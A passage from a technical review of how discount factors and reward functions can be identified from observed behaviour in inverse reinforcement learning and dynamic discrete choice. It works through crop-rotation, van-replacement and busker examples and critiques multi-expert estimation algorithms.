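Hao and colleagues also tried a shape restriction on farmers' real planting choices. A farmer who plants corn two years running earns money now but depletes the soil, whereas soybeans enrich it for the next crop. The choice depends on how much the farmer cares about later harvests. Hao and colleagues used satellite images of Story County from 2012 to 2023 and treated each of the 583,390 pixels as a field. Because planting patterns differ between fields, they sorted the fields statistically into three types, each with its own rewards and discount factor. They assumed that the reward from planting corn after corn never falls when an index of its profitability rises.

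For the third of fields where farmers planted corn after corn about 40 per cent of the time, this assumption puts γ between 0.681 and 0.848. The lower limit arises because these farmers planted corn after corn 43.1 per cent of the time when its profitability was medium, but only 41.6 per cent of the time when it was high. If they ignored the future, corn would have to become less rewarding as it became more profitable, which the assumption forbids. Farmers who look ahead might plant less because planting corn again reduces future rewards by more in the high-profit years. The upper limit comes from the move from low to medium profitability, where this loss of future rewards shrinks. If γ were too high, that change alone would more than explain the observed rise in planting, and the immediate reward would have to fall as profitability rose.

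A result that depends on a difference of 1.5 percentage points is fragile. The calculation also depends on the probabilities of year-to-year changes in profitability, which Hao and colleagues estimated from only 16 yearly changes and then smoothed. Without the smoothing, the interval becomes 0.459 to 0.629, which does not overlap with the first one. Two other ways of sorting the fields give intervals of 0 to 0.954 and 0 to 0.771. For fields that almost always alternate crops, no discount factor satisfies the assumption, and Hao and colleagues take this as a failure of the assumption. I read the study as a demonstration of the method, not as a measurement of how patient Iowa's farmers are.

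### Setting one action's reward to zero

All the results for the van firm assume that the reward for replacing is zero at every age. Rawat and Rust call this assumption "far from innocuous", although econometricians call it a normalisation, which suggests a harmless choice of units. The assumption fixes one reward in every state, and if those values are wrong, the estimates of the other rewards will be wrong too.

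Setting the action's reward to zero does not affect the inferred γ if the true reward for that action is the same in every state. For example, if the firm gets the same price for its used van whatever the van's age, every estimate of γ in the table stays the same. If the price instead falls by 0.5 with each step in age, the cubed cost gives a γ of 0.74 instead of 0.67, and the upper limit from monotonicity rises from 0.89 to 0.93.

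Setting a reward to zero also doesn't distort γ when the other restrictions leave that reward completely free. Komarova and colleagues proved this for linear rewards, and Hao and colleagues extended it to rewards without a formula. In one of their examples, a firm decides each period whether to operate in a market. They set only the reward for staying out to zero, and treat the scrap value a firm gets for its equipment when it leaves as unknown. Assuming that demand doesn't affect the scrap value or the firm's costs is enough to recover γ but not the costs, so any prediction that depends on the costs also depends on what else the researcher assumes to determine them.

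In their crop study, Hao and colleagues set the reward for soybeans to zero, although soybean prices plainly affect it. To justify this, they show that their monotonicity assumption keeps its meaning if this year's crop has the same expected effect on next year's soybean reward at every level of profitability, and readers can judge whether that condition is plausible.

### The noise is part of the form

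A formula for rewards identifies γ only together with a formula for the noise. The softmax rule converts a frequency of 90 per cent into a difference in Q of 2.20, and another distribution of shocks would give a different value. If the difference between the van firm's two shocks follows a normal distribution, the squared cost gives a γ of 0.29 instead of 0.38, the cubed cost gives 0.58 instead of 0.67, and the cost that appears only in old age gives 0.79 instead of 0.89. All six combinations fit the three frequencies perfectly.

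In the extreme case, where the researcher leaves the noise distribution unrestricted, Norets and Tang find that every γ from 0 to 1 remains possible. Abbring and Daljord describe an intermediate result for a model whose rewards follow a formula. In that model, the data can identify a single γ if the researcher knows the noise distribution exactly, but a set of discount factors fits if the distribution may differ from the assumed one.

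### Defending a functional form

A good fit is useful evidence for the reward formula only when there are many more states than coefficients. A van with twenty possible ages would give twenty frequencies, and a cost function with two coefficients could easily fail to match them. Even then, the fit tests the reward formula, the noise distribution and the assumption of exponential discounting together, so a poor fit doesn't show which of them is wrong.

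Better support for a restriction comes from outside the choice data. Repair bills would show directly how a van's running costs grow with age. In her studies of shipping, Myrto Kalouptsidi used separate data on entry costs and scrap values instead of setting a reward to zero. Sometimes the rules of an activity determine the reward. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis in which the server receives a reward of 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it. That study used the known reward to infer players' beliefs about their serves, but a known reward is equally useful for inferring γ.

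When no such evidence exists, a researcher can report how the estimate changes across formulas that seem reasonable. For the van firm, the three remaining cost functions and two noise distributions give discount factors from 0.29 to 0.89.

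## Observing several agents or several environments

A researcher who does not want to assume a formula for the reward function can collect more behaviour instead. A second policy helps if it comes from the same reward function, either because the same agent is in a new environment or because another agent shares the reward function but has a different discount factor. The reward function then has to fit both policies. If the researcher knows the discount factors, two policies are often enough to recover the reward function. If the discount factors are unknown and the reward function is unrestricted, observing two agents in one environment is not enough to determine the discount factors. Observing three agents, or one agent in two environments, is sometimes enough.

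### Two policies and one reward

Take two softmax agents with the same reward function. They may have different discount factors, γ₁ and γ₂, and face different transition probabilities, p₁ and p₂. The general formula for rewards that fit a policy applies to each:

r(s, a) = log π₁(a | s) + V₁(s) − γ₁ Σₛ′ p₁(s′ | s, a) V₁(s′)

r(s, a) = log π₂(a | s) + V₂(s) − γ₂ Σₛ′ p₂(s′ | s, a) V₂(s′)

Subtracting one line from the other removes the reward and leaves |S| × |A| equations, one for each state-action pair. If the researcher knows the policies, the transition probabilities and both discount factors, the only unknowns are the 2|S| values of V₁ and V₂, and the equations are linear in them.

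Adding a constant c to every reward raises V₁ by c/(1 − γ₁) and V₂ by c/(1 − γ₂) in every state and changes neither policy, so the equations always leave this freedom. Cao and colleagues call a pair of decision problems value-distinguishing if the equations leave no other freedom. They prove that, for such a pair, at most one reward function fits both policies, up to an added constant.

Their definition is hard to check directly, but Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) showed how to check it by calculation in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They put the coefficients of the equations in a matrix with 2|S| columns and compute its rank, the number of independent equations. The reward is identified up to a constant if and only if the rank is 2|S| − 1. The matrix contains only transition probabilities and discount factors, so a researcher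 can check the condition before observing any behaviour. In 100 randomly generated problems with 18 states and 5 actions, the rank was always 35, as the condition requires. The condition also held in a 100-state grid for two agents with the same γ of 0.9 whose moves went astray at different rates.

When both agents act in the same environment and differ only in their discount factors, the condition is the same as for recovering a state-only reward from a single agent with a known γ. Constants must be the only functions of the state whose expected value next period does not depend on the action.

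The firm with one van satisfies it. With γ = 0.9, the firm keeps a new van 90 per cent of the time and an old one 50 per cent. A second firm with the same rewards and γ = 0.5 keeps a new van 94 per cent of the time and an old one 63 per cent, because it cares less about having a new van next period. Earlier calculations had to assume that replacing a van pays the same at either age. Now let replacing a new van pay τ more than replacing an old one, perhaps because it fetches a better price. The value of having a new van instead of an old one is then τ plus the log ratio of the replacement frequencies, which is 1.61 for the first firm and 1.80 for the second. The log-odds of keeping an old van are 0.55 higher at the second firm, so

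0.9(τ + 1.61) − 0.5(τ + 1.80) = 0.55.

The solution is τ = 0, so the researcher no longer has to assume it.

This answer is more precise when the firms' discount factors are further apart, because an error in the 0.55 changes τ by that error divided by the difference between the discount factors. Here τ would be off by 2.5 times the error, but with discount factors of 0.9 and 0.85 it would be off by 20 times the error. Cao and colleagues note that in the general problem, too, a nearly redundant set of equations magnifies every error in the estimated policies and transition probabilities.

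Errors in the transition probabilities can also make the rank look higher than it is. Rolland and colleagues therefore give a safety margin based on how far the estimated matrix is from having a lower rank. With four actions, discount factors of at most 0.9 and an error of at most 0.01 in each transition table, the second-smallest singular value of the matrix must exceed about 0.025.

### What more agents cannot reveal

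Some parts of the reward stay hidden however many agents the researcher observes. Rolland and colleagues prove this for any environment with an exogenous variable, one that changes independently of the agent's actions and the rest of the state. The weather is an example. Because an agent can't affect the weather, its choices don't show whether it prefers sun to rain, just as they don't show whether it prefers days to nights.

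This does not matter for predictions in which the agent still cannot control the weather. Rolland and colleagues give a second rank condition for such cases. It holds when observing an agent in the new environment would add nothing to what the researcher already knows about the reward. They tested it on a model of a firm that invests under fluctuating productivity, with 400 combinations of capital and productivity. Two firms facing different amounts of fluctuation gave a matrix of rank 552, below the 799 needed to identify the reward. Yet any reward that fitted both firms' behaviour correctly predicted investment in a third environment, where productivity fluctuated at least fifteen times as much. When they assumed the reward was a weighted sum of three known features, they could identify it exactly from the two firms' behaviour.

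In a grid with wind, observing four agents that faced different wind patterns gave as much information about the reward as observing any number of such agents could. This information was enough to predict behaviour under other wind patterns.

### Two agents with unknown discount factors

All these results take the discount factors as given. Suppose now that the researcher doesn't know them and observes two agents in the same environment. Write D for V₁ − V₂ and G for γ₁V₁ − γ₂V₂. The subtracted equations become

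log π₁(a | s) − log π₂(a | s) = Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) G(s′) − D(s).

The discount factors have disappeared into D and G. At best, the researcher can work out these two functions up to a constant. But for any two different discount factors, the value function

V₁ = (G − γ₂D) / (γ₁ − γ₂)

produces exactly the same D and G, and the general formula then supplies a reward that fits both agents. So with unrestricted rewards, every pair of different discount factors fits the behaviour of two agents in one environment.

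For the two van firms, the price difference τ adjusts to whatever the researcher assumes:

| Assumed γ, first firm | Assumed γ, second firm | Inferred τ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.80 |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | −0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | −3.41 |

The last row reverses the order of the two firms and still fits perfectly, so their behaviour does not even show which of them is more patient. A researcher who knows that used vans sell for more when they are newer could rule out a negative τ, but that is a restriction on the reward.

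Observing a third agent can make the discount factors identifiable. The first agent's value function must then satisfy both the formula above with the second agent and the corresponding formula with the third. Up to a constant, this gives |S| − 1 conditions on the three discount factors. Suppose that the rank condition for a single environment holds, and that no weighted sum of V₁, V₂ and V₃ is constant across states unless all the weights are zero. Comparing the coefficients of the three functions then shows that only the true discount factors satisfy the conditions.

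This result requires at least four states. With two, as in the van example, each new firm adds one equation and one unknown discount factor, so observing more firms does not resolve the ambiguity. The result also assumes that the policies are known exactly. If the three agents are almost equally patient, their value functions are almost the same, and small errors in the estimated policies can lead to very different answers.

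### Searching for discount factors that fit

Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, studied several experts with unknown discount factors and one shared reward. (Their first author is not the Yao of the mobile phone study.) They assume that the reward depends only on the state the agent arrives in, so expert k satisfies

log π_k(a | s) = Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) [r(s′) + γ_k V_k(s′)] − V_k(s).

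For any guess at the discount factors, the equations form a linear system. K experts give K|A||S| equations in (K + 1)|S| unknowns, which are the |S| rewards and K|S| values. With three experts, four states and three actions, there are 36 equations in 16 unknowns.

By their Proposition 2, if the equations for a given guess of the discount factors contradict each other, no reward fits all the experts. If the equations are consistent and have rank (K + 1)|S| − 1, exactly one reward fits, up to an added constant. If the rank is lower, several rewards fit. A wrong guess can also produce a unique reward, but that reward is generally false, because the true reward would make an expert with a different discount factor behave differently. In the van firms example, assuming discount factors of 0.9 and 0.7 gives a unique reward and a perfect fit, with no sign that τ is wrong by 1.80.

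Each expert adds |A||S| equations but only |S| values and one discount factor, so Yao and colleagues expected wrong guesses to fail more often as the number of experts grew. They tried every combination of discount factors from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, which is about a million combinations for three experts. They used three small problems:

- a toy problem with one real decision, between rewards that differ in size and in how reliably the agent reaches them;
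- a grid with a small reward in one corner and a large one in another;
- a grid in which the agent can walk along a cliff to reach a large reward.

In every problem, the system with three experts was consistent only for the true discount factors. When Yao and colleagues kept only two experts in the toy problem, the system was consistent for every pair of different discount factors, and each pair gave its own unique reward.

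To see how much this mattered, they used those rewards to plan in 100 new versions of the problem, with random transition probabilities and discount factors. They measured the value lost as a share of the maximum obtainable under the true reward. For about 40 per cent of the rewards, the average loss was more than half, even though these rewards had reproduced the two experts' behaviour perfectly.

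### How far the grid search can be trusted

The search ruled out the wrong combinations on the grid, but not all wrong combinations. The true discount factors in these experiments are all multiples of 0.01, so the grid contains them. Because the test requires an exact fit, it would miss any other solutions on a curve or surface that passes between the grid points.

This happens in the toy problem. The experts have a real choice only in the starting state, where each has three actions, so each policy gives two independent numbers. Two experts give four numbers, fewer than the total number of unknown reward differences and discount factors. Three experts give six, but infinitely many sets of discount factors still satisfy the equations. If the noise in the experts' choices has size 1, a set close to 0.20, 0.42 and 0.90 fits their behaviour as well as the true 0.30, 0.50 and 0.95. The claim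 that three experts were enough is therefore wrong for this problem, although the grid search seemed to support it.

In problems with more choices, fewer experts may do. If the rank condition for a single environment holds, one expert's policy determines V_k and the sum W_k = r + γ_kV_k, both up to a constant. For any assumed γ_k, the reward is then W_k − γ_kV_k. A second expert with the same reward adds the requirement

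W₁ − γ₁V₁ = W₂ − γ₂V₂ + constant.

With three or more states, this usually has one solution for the two discount factors, but not when one value function is a multiple of the other plus a constant. For example, suppose two buskers agree on the value of the takings in square A and in square B, and their log ratios of choosing A over B are 1 and 0.5. The second busker's discount factor is then half the first's, but 0.8 and 0.4 fit as well as 0.5 and 0.25.

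The number of experts matters less than one would expect from counting equations. A third expert in the toy problem faces the same single decision as the first two, but a second expert in a richer environment may reveal both discount factors.

### Do different people share a reward?

Any inference from several agents depends on the agents having the same reward function. Yao and colleagues give the example of doctors deciding when to take patients off a ventilator, and interpret an aggressive approach as a short planning horizon. But a doctor who removes the ventilator early may instead have a different reward function, one that gives more weight to avoiding infection or less weight to avoiding having to put the patient back on the ventilator.

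A difference in rewards can look exactly like impatience. Suppose that both van firms have a γ of 0.9, but the second has cheaper repairs, so keeping a van of either age is worth 0.72 more to it. It then keeps a new van 94 per cent of the time and an old one 63 per cent, exactly like the firm with γ = 0.5 and ordinary repair costs. A researcher who knows that τ is zero and that the first firm's γ is 0.9, but assumes that the firms have equal rewards, will wrongly conclude that the second firm is much less patient.

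Behaviour can sometimes refute the assumption that the firms share a reward. A van that is kept will be old next period whatever its present age, so under a shared reward, the gap between the log-odds of keeping a new van and an old one must be the same at both firms. In the example, it is 2.20. If the second firm kept old vans 70 per cent of the time instead of 63, its gap would be about 1.90, and no shared reward would fit, whatever the discount factors. If one firm had cheaper repairs that benefited both ages equally, its gap would not change, so this test would not detect the difference in rewards.

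A researcher needs some reason outside the data to think that tastes are equal. Randomly assigning two groups different contracts does not provide one, since it changes their environments but not their discount factors. The assumption of equal tastes would hold for copies of one machine trained with different discount factors, because the programmer gave them the same reward. It is much harder to defend for people, because traits that make someone patient, such as wealth or good health, often also affect what they enjoy. Yao and colleagues call the shared reward a first step and leave for later work the case where both rewards and planning horizons vary.

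### One agent in two environments

Observing the same agent before and after a change in its environment avoids comparisons between people. Rolland and colleagues suggest doing this when an environment changes over time and the agent adapts. The agent now has a single discount factor, so the subtracted equations are

log π₁(a | s) − log π₂(a | s) = γ Σₛ′ [p₁(s′ | s, a) V₁(s′) − p₂(s′ | s, a) V₂(s′)] − V₁(s) + V₂(s).

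There are |S| × |A| equations. The unknowns are γ and 2|S| values, but one of the values can be chosen freely because of the added constant, which leaves 2|S| unknowns. The number of equations equals the number of unknowns with two actions and exceeds it with three or more.

Suppose that the van firm with γ = 0.9 switches to the more durable vans described earlier, which have an even chance of staying new for another period. The firm changes its behaviour:

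| | Keeps a new van | Keeps an old van |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary vans | 90% | 50% |
| Durable vans | 93.3% | 35.9% |

Keeping an old van has the same immediate reward and the same consequence as before, so the firm keeps old vans less often only because a new van has become more valuable. The log-odds of keeping an old van fall by 0.58. The log ratio of the replacement frequencies rises from 1.61 to 2.26, so the advantage of a new van over an old one has grown by 0.65, whatever τ is. The discount factor is 0.58/0.65, or about 0.90. The change in the log-odds of keeping a new van then gives τ, and the remaining rewards can then be found up to a constant.

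Some changes in the environment are less useful. Suppose instead that one replacement van in five turns out to be as bad as an old one. The firm then keeps new vans 91.9 per cent of the time and old ones 55.7 per cent. The log-odds rise by the same 0.23 at both ages, which gives only one equation for γ and τ. That equation holds if γ is 0.9 and τ is 0, or if γ is 0.5 and τ is 1.01. If γ is known, this change satisfies the rank condition and identifies the reward. The rank condition therefore does not guarantee that an unknown γ can be recovered.

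The theorems by Cao and colleagues and by Rolland and colleagues assume that γ is known, so they do not settle the general case, but the form of the equations gives a weaker result. For each γ, the equations are linear in the values and can be consistent only if certain determinants are zero. Each determinant is a polynomial in γ of degree at most 2|S| − 1, and γ = 1 is always a root. If at least one of these polynomials is not zero everywhere, at most 2|S| − 2 discount factors below 1 can fit, though more than one may remain. In the example with unreliable replacements, the polynomial is zero everywhere, so the bound does not apply.

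The agent's reward must also stay the same when its environment changes. For example, durable vans may be cheaper to run when old. If that raises the reward for keeping an old van by just 0.1, the calculation gives a γ of 0.74 instead of 0.90. The firm must also know that the durable vans last longer.

### Choosing which environments to observe

If some environments reveal much more than others, a researcher who can choose between them should pick the most informative ones. A robotics laboratory, for instance, can easily change an object's weight, but each demonstration takes a skilled operator's time. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for choosing environments. The learner first observes the expert in each available environment to get a rough estimate of the reward. It then repeatedly picks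 the environment in which the expert's behaviour is most sensitive to the parts of the reward that are still uncertain.

They prove that, after the first phase, the worst loss from planning with the learnt reward shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of demonstrations. The number of available environments affects the length of the first phase but not this rate.

In an experiment with 100 random mazes, a version that skipped the first phase did as well after 20 demonstrations as taking the mazes in turn did after 100. It often chose mazes in which the expert could not reach any goal. These can be informative, because an expert wandering at random in an open maze shows that all the squares it can reach are equally good. The advantage of choosing actively depends on how the environments differ. When Villin and colleagues generated ten environments that were all about equally different,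 choosing actively barely beat taking them in turn, with worst-case losses in new environments of 0.029 and 0.032. When some were near-duplicates and others unusual, the losses were 0.126 and 0.196.

The method does not estimate a discount factor. It assumes that the expert acts for a known, fixed number of periods and weights rewards in all of them equally, which is equivalent to setting γ to 1. It also assumes that the expert's noise level is known and that the reward function is the same in every environment.

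A learner that did not know γ would have to look for environments in which the remaining candidates predict different behaviour. In the waiting example, an agent with γ = 0.5 and L = 4 behaves identically to one with γ = 0.8 and L = 2.5 when the delay is one period. At three periods, the first waits 38 per cent of the time and the second 57 per cent. At ten periods, the figures are 27 and 32 per cent. The three-period delay separates the two agents best, but the learner can only work this out after its first observations have narrowed down the combinations of γ and L.

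## Algorithms that estimate both quantities

After restricting the reward function or recording behaviour in several environments, a researcher still has to compute the discount factor γ and the reward that fit best. Most algorithms do this by trying out pairs of the two. They return a value of γ even if the data do not determine one. When many pairs fit equally well, that value depends on where the search started or on how the algorithm breaks ties.

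### Alternating updates

One obvious method is to hold γ fixed and find the best reward, then hold that reward fixed and find the best γ, and repeat until nothing changes. In the waiting example, with one delay and a small reward of 1, the data show only that γL = 2. Alternating updates then produce the following:

| Starting γ | Reward step | γ step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | L = 2/0.9 = 2.22 | γ = 2/2.22 = 0.9 |
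| 0.3 | L = 2/0.3 = 6.67 | γ = 2/6.67 = 0.3 |

The reward step already fits the data perfectly, so the γ step cannot improve the fit. The method stops after one round and returns the starting value of γ.

Changing both quantities at once does not help, because different starting points can lead to different answers that fit the recorded choices perfectly. Gradient ascent takes small steps in the direction in which the likelihood (the probability of the recorded choices) rises fastest. Starting from γ = 0.5, it ends at γ = 0.66 and L = 3.03 if L starts at 3, and at γ = 0.33 and L = 5.99 if L starts at 6.

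Alternating updates can also fail when the data do identify γ. Suppose the researcher observes the agent at delays of one, two and three periods, so that only γ = 0.5 fits exactly, with L = 4 and a small reward s of 1. If γ starts at 0.9, the reward step sets L to about 8.75 and s to about 7. The γ step then moves γ only to 0.8999, because any larger change would worsen the fit with L and s held at those values. A program that stops when γ changes by less than 0.001 would report 0.9.

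### Profile likelihood and nested search

A better approach is to find the best reward separately for each γ and record how well each pair fits. The resulting curve is the profile likelihood:

ℓ*(γ) = max over r of ℓ(γ, r),

where ℓ is the logarithm of the likelihood. The table shows how far ℓ* falls below its highest value in the waiting example, if the recorded frequencies equal the agent's true probabilities.

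| γ | One delay, any number of choices | Three delays, 100 choices at each | Three delays, 10,000 choices at each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.17 | 17 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.11 | 11 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.35 | 35 |

With one delay, the curve is flat for every γ above 0. With three delays, it peaks at 0.5, but the peak is low with only 100 choices at each delay. The usual standard excludes a value with 95 per cent confidence if the curve there is more than 1.92 below its peak. By that standard, 100 choices at each delay exclude no value in the table, while 10,000 exclude every value except 0.5.

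To compute the curve, an outer loop goes through values of γ, and an inner loop finds the reward that best fits the agent's behaviour at each one. *Auctions Meet Bandits* (2025) uses this nested search, with a grid of γ values, to estimate bidders' discount factors and the value they place on a conversion, such as a sale. Nesting changes only the order of the calculations, so the answer is the same as from minimising the error over both quantities at once.

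The study also estimates a single discount factor for all keywords. For each γ, it fits a separate value to each keyword, then selects the γ with the lowest average error across keywords. Averaging many shallow error curves can give a more reliable estimate, but not if every curve is flat.

The main drawback of nested search is the amount of computation it requires. As Rawat and Rust explain, the inner loop has to solve the decision problem again for each reward the search tries. The simplest way to solve it is to start with a guess at V and apply the Bellman equation repeatedly. Each pass multiplies the largest possible error by γ, so reducing it to a thousandth takes about 10 passes at γ = 0.5, 66 at 0.9 and nearly 700 at 0.99. Each pass takes on the order of |A||S|² operations. Policy iteration, an alternative, needs only a few rounds even when γ is close to 1, but each round takes on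 the order of |S|³ operations.

An exclusion restriction can make the reward search unnecessary. Abbring and Daljord's equation contains the discount factor γ but no unknown rewards, so the researcher can solve it for γ first and then calculate the rewards from the choice probabilities. The formula for the waiting agent at three delays works the same way.

### One gradient for both quantities

Giwa and Lee estimate γ and the reward together by gradient ascent. They write the reward of a state as a weighted sum of known features, r(s) = θ·φ(s), and assume that the probability of a whole path τ through the states is

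p(τ) ∝ exp( r(s₀) + γ r(s₁) + γ² r(s₂) + … ).

They derive this model by choosing the most random distribution over paths whose discounted feature totals match the expert's. The log-likelihood then has two gradients:

- for the weights θ: Σₜ γᵗ × (observed average of φ at time t − predicted average);
- for the discount factor γ: Σₜ t γᵗ⁻¹ × (observed average reward at time t − predicted average).

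Both averages in the second line use the current estimate of the reward. The algorithm raises γ if the expert collects more reward late in its paths than the model predicts, and lowers it if the expert collects less. In each round, the algorithm adds a small multiple of each gradient to the corresponding estimate.

Giwa and Lee also add a penalty to the γ gradient to keep γ between 0 and 1. They write the penalty as a constant, which would shift the estimate at any value of γ, but report that it had no effect unless γ was near 0 or 1. This suggests that their program applies the penalty only near those values.

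In a simulated 5 × 5 grid where moves succeed 70 per cent of the time, the algorithm's estimate of the discount factor γ was generally within 0.02 of the true value when few states had rewards, and within 0.03 when many did. In one grid with many rewards and a true γ of 0.8, the estimate improved from 0.79 with 150 paths to 0.80 with 240. In an Objectworld with 121 states, the algorithm recovered a γ of 0.45 exactly and estimated 0.89 when the true value was 0.88. The learnt reward in the Objectworld was most accurate where the true reward was not negative.

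These results are surprisingly good, because the demonstrations came from an expert that always took the best action, and such an expert often behaves identically over a wide range of discount factors. The perfectly optimising forester, for instance, signs at every γ above 0.894. She makes the same choices with γ = 0.9 as with γ = 0.99, so no algorithm could use them to estimate γ to within 0.02 in both cases. The accuracy of Giwa and Lee's estimates must therefore depend on the particular tasks, or on details such as the starting values and the number of rounds. They reported only a few of their runs, so it is hard to tell which.

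The theory behind the method does not explain the accuracy either. Giwa and Lee acknowledge that different parameters can give the same likelihood, but argue that a sparse reward solves this problem. They also claim that the log-likelihood is concave when rewards are not negative, in which case gradient ascent could not stop at a local maximum that is not the global one. The waiting example contradicts both claims. It has only two rewards, yet γ = 0.5 with L = 4 fits as well as γ = 0.8 with L = 2.5. Halfway between these pairs, at γ = 0.65 and L = 3.25, the model predicts that the agent waits 75.3 per cent of the time instead of 73.1, so the fit is worse. The log-likelihood is therefore lower halfway between two of its highest points, which is impossible for a concave function.

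### Impatience or growing noise

The path model can produce a definite estimate of γ even when a softmax agent's behaviour would not reveal it. The reason is an assumption about noise. Suppose that moves are certain and the agent has reached time t. Its past is now fixed, so the probability of each possible future is proportional to

exp( γᵗ [ r(sₜ) + γ r(sₜ₊₁) + γ² r(sₜ₊₂) + … ] ).

The sum in square brackets is the value of that future as seen from time t. The factor γᵗ in front of it shrinks all differences in value, which has the same effect as making the noise 1/γᵗ times as large. With γ = 0.9, the noise is effectively 2.9 times as large after ten periods as at the start.

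Take the busker who picks tomorrow's square every evening, but without his coin. He earns 2 more in square A than in square B, and his γ is 0.5. The softmax model and the path model agree on the first evening, then diverge:

| Evening | Softmax agent picks A | Path model predicts A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 73% |
| 2 | 73% | 62% |
| 3 | 73% | 56% |
| 4 | 73% | 53% |

Nothing about his situation changes from one evening to the next, yet the path model predicts that his choices will become almost random.

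A researcher who fits the path model to a busker with constant noise will get the wrong discount factor. His log-odds of choosing A are 1 every evening, but the model requires them to be γᵗ times the difference in takings. These match only if γ is 1, so the estimate rises to 1, its upper limit, however impatient he is. If he gets tired and his log-odds fall by 10 per cent each evening, the estimate is 0.9, whatever his true γ. The estimate here measures only how his noise changes, but in a problem with a real choice between near and distant rewards, it would reflect both his patience and his noise.

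Giwa and Lee's method works only if the reward is a fixed function of known features of the state, the researcher knows the transition probabilities, and the noise grows at exactly the rate 1/γ per period. The last condition is the hardest to defend, because there is no reason an impatient person should become careless faster than a patient one.

A gradient method can avoid this assumption by using the softmax agent. Herman, Gindele and colleagues (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics*, estimated the reward together with the transition probabilities, and with the agent's possibly mistaken beliefs about them, while holding γ fixed. The same calculation works for γ. Differentiating the soft Bellman equation gives

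∂Q(s, a)/∂γ = Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) [ V(s′) + γ Σₐ′ π(a′ | s′) ∂Q(s′, a′)/∂γ ].

The term V(s′) is the direct effect of giving more weight to the next state, and the rest is the effect on the value of that state. For given rewards and γ, these equations are linear and have one solution. The gradient of log π(a | s) is then the derivative of Q(s, a) minus its average over the actions in that state. Herman and colleagues solve the corresponding equations for their parameters by repeated substitution. Each pass takes on the order of (|S||A|)² operations for each parameter, compared with (|S||A|)³ for solving the equations directly.

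With this gradient, noise stays the same over time, but the identification problem returns. The softmax busker's behaviour is consistent with every positive γ, so the algorithm would stop at the first pair of γ and reward function it reached that fit the behaviour.

Giwa and Lee addressed the case of several experts in a follow-up paper, *A Marginal Log-Likelihood Approach for the Estimation of Discount Factors* (2021). In general, a marginal likelihood averages over the unknown quantities that are not of direct interest, whereas a profile likelihood sets them to their best-fitting values. The weight each possible value gets in the average can therefore affect the estimate of γ.

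### A linear programme for several experts

Yao and colleagues developed two nested algorithms for experts who share a reward but have different discount factors. The first is for experts who always choose the best action. It extends Ng and Russell's linear programme, which finds a reward that makes the expert's action better than the next-best action by the widest possible margin.

The naive extension adds up these margins over all experts and states, and chooses the reward and all the discount factors to maximise the total. Yao and colleagues found that this fails in their toy problem. From the starting state, an expert has three options:

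- go straight to a final state, which pays 10, with a 95 per cent chance of success;
- go through a state that pays 6, with a 90 per cent chance of success, then collect the 10;
- go through a state that pays 7, with a 60 per cent chance of success, then collect the 10.

If the expert's move fails, it stays in place and can try again. The direct route is best if γ is below about 0.43, the route through 6 is best between 0.43 and 0.88, and the route through 7 is best above 0.88.

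Given one expert of each type, the naive programme assigned them discount factors of 0, 1 and 1, and put the whole reward in the final state. An expert with γ = 1 is indifferent to when it reaches that state, so all three routes are equally good for it. This solution is valid because each expert's action only has to be at least as good as the alternatives. Leaving two of the experts with no margin allows the programme to obtain a very wide one for the third.

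The corrected algorithm rules out such ties in an inner loop. For each proposed set of discount factors, it does the following:

1. Solve a linear programme to find where a shared reward can make each expert's action strictly better than the alternatives.
2. Reject the discount factors if this leaves any two experts indistinguishable in every state.
3. Otherwise, solve another linear programme for the reward that maximises the smallest margin found in those places, less a penalty on the size of the reward.
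4. Use the result as the score for these discount factors.

The outer loop looks for the discount factors with the highest score. Trying every combination on a fine grid would be slow, so Yao and colleagues used Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the scores found so far and then tries a combination that the model predicts may score well. "Bayesian" here refers to uncertainty about the scores, and the method does not calculate how probable each discount factor is.

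The margin is only a rule for choosing among solutions that fit the behaviour, so a high score is not evidence that the discount factors are right. For example, suppose a perfect optimiser always waits one step for a reward of L instead of taking a reward of 1 now. The margin is γL − 1, so if L can be at most 10, maximising the margin gives γ = 1 and L = 10, even though γ = 0.5 and L = 4 also explain the behaviour.

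### The entropy version

The second algorithm is for softmax experts. If γ is known, maximum causal entropy IRL can either find the most random policy that matches the expert's discounted feature totals or find the reward that maximises the likelihood of the expert's behaviour. These two problems are equivalent by strong duality, and researchers usually solve the likelihood problem because it is easier.

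Yao and colleagues prove that strong duality fails when both the reward and the discount factors are unknown. They also show that maximising the likelihood over both jointly may not reproduce the experts' policies.

The reason is that their likelihood multiplies the log probability of the choice at time t by γᵗ. For example, the busker without a coin picks A 73 per cent of the time. The average log probability of his choices is −0.58, so the discounted total is −0.58/(1 − γ), which is −1.16 at γ = 0.5 and −5.8 at γ = 0.9. Both values of γ can fit his behaviour perfectly, but the lower one scores better only because it gives less weight to later choices. The appendix is inconsistent about the direction of this bias, but the example shows that it is downward. An ordinary likelihood weights every recorded choice equally, so it avoids this bias, and the result is no argument against the profile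 likelihood.

Yao and colleagues' solution is again a nested search. For each proposed set of discount factors, the algorithm fits a shared reward by maximum likelihood, which works because the discount factors are fixed. It then checks whether the resulting policies match the experts' discounted feature totals. The set's score is the total discounted entropy of the policies if the mismatch is small enough, and minus the size of the mismatch otherwise. Bayesian optimisation uses these scores to pick the next set to try.

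This score has the opposite bias. The busker's discounted entropy is 1.16 at γ = 0.5 and 5.8 at γ = 0.9, so the algorithm picks the highest discount factor that fits. Yao and colleagues note that if every combination fits, the problem has no attainable solution.

### What the nested algorithms recovered

Yao and colleagues ran both algorithms on three experts in each of their three problems. A perfect optimiser's policy is best for a range of discount factors, so for the linear programme the table gives each expert's true range.

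| Problem | Linear programme: true ranges | Learnt γ | Entropy version: true γ | Learnt γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy | 0–0.43, 0.43–0.87, 0.87–1 | 0, 0.35, 1 | 0.3, 0.5, 0.95 | 0.53, 0.82, 0.98 |
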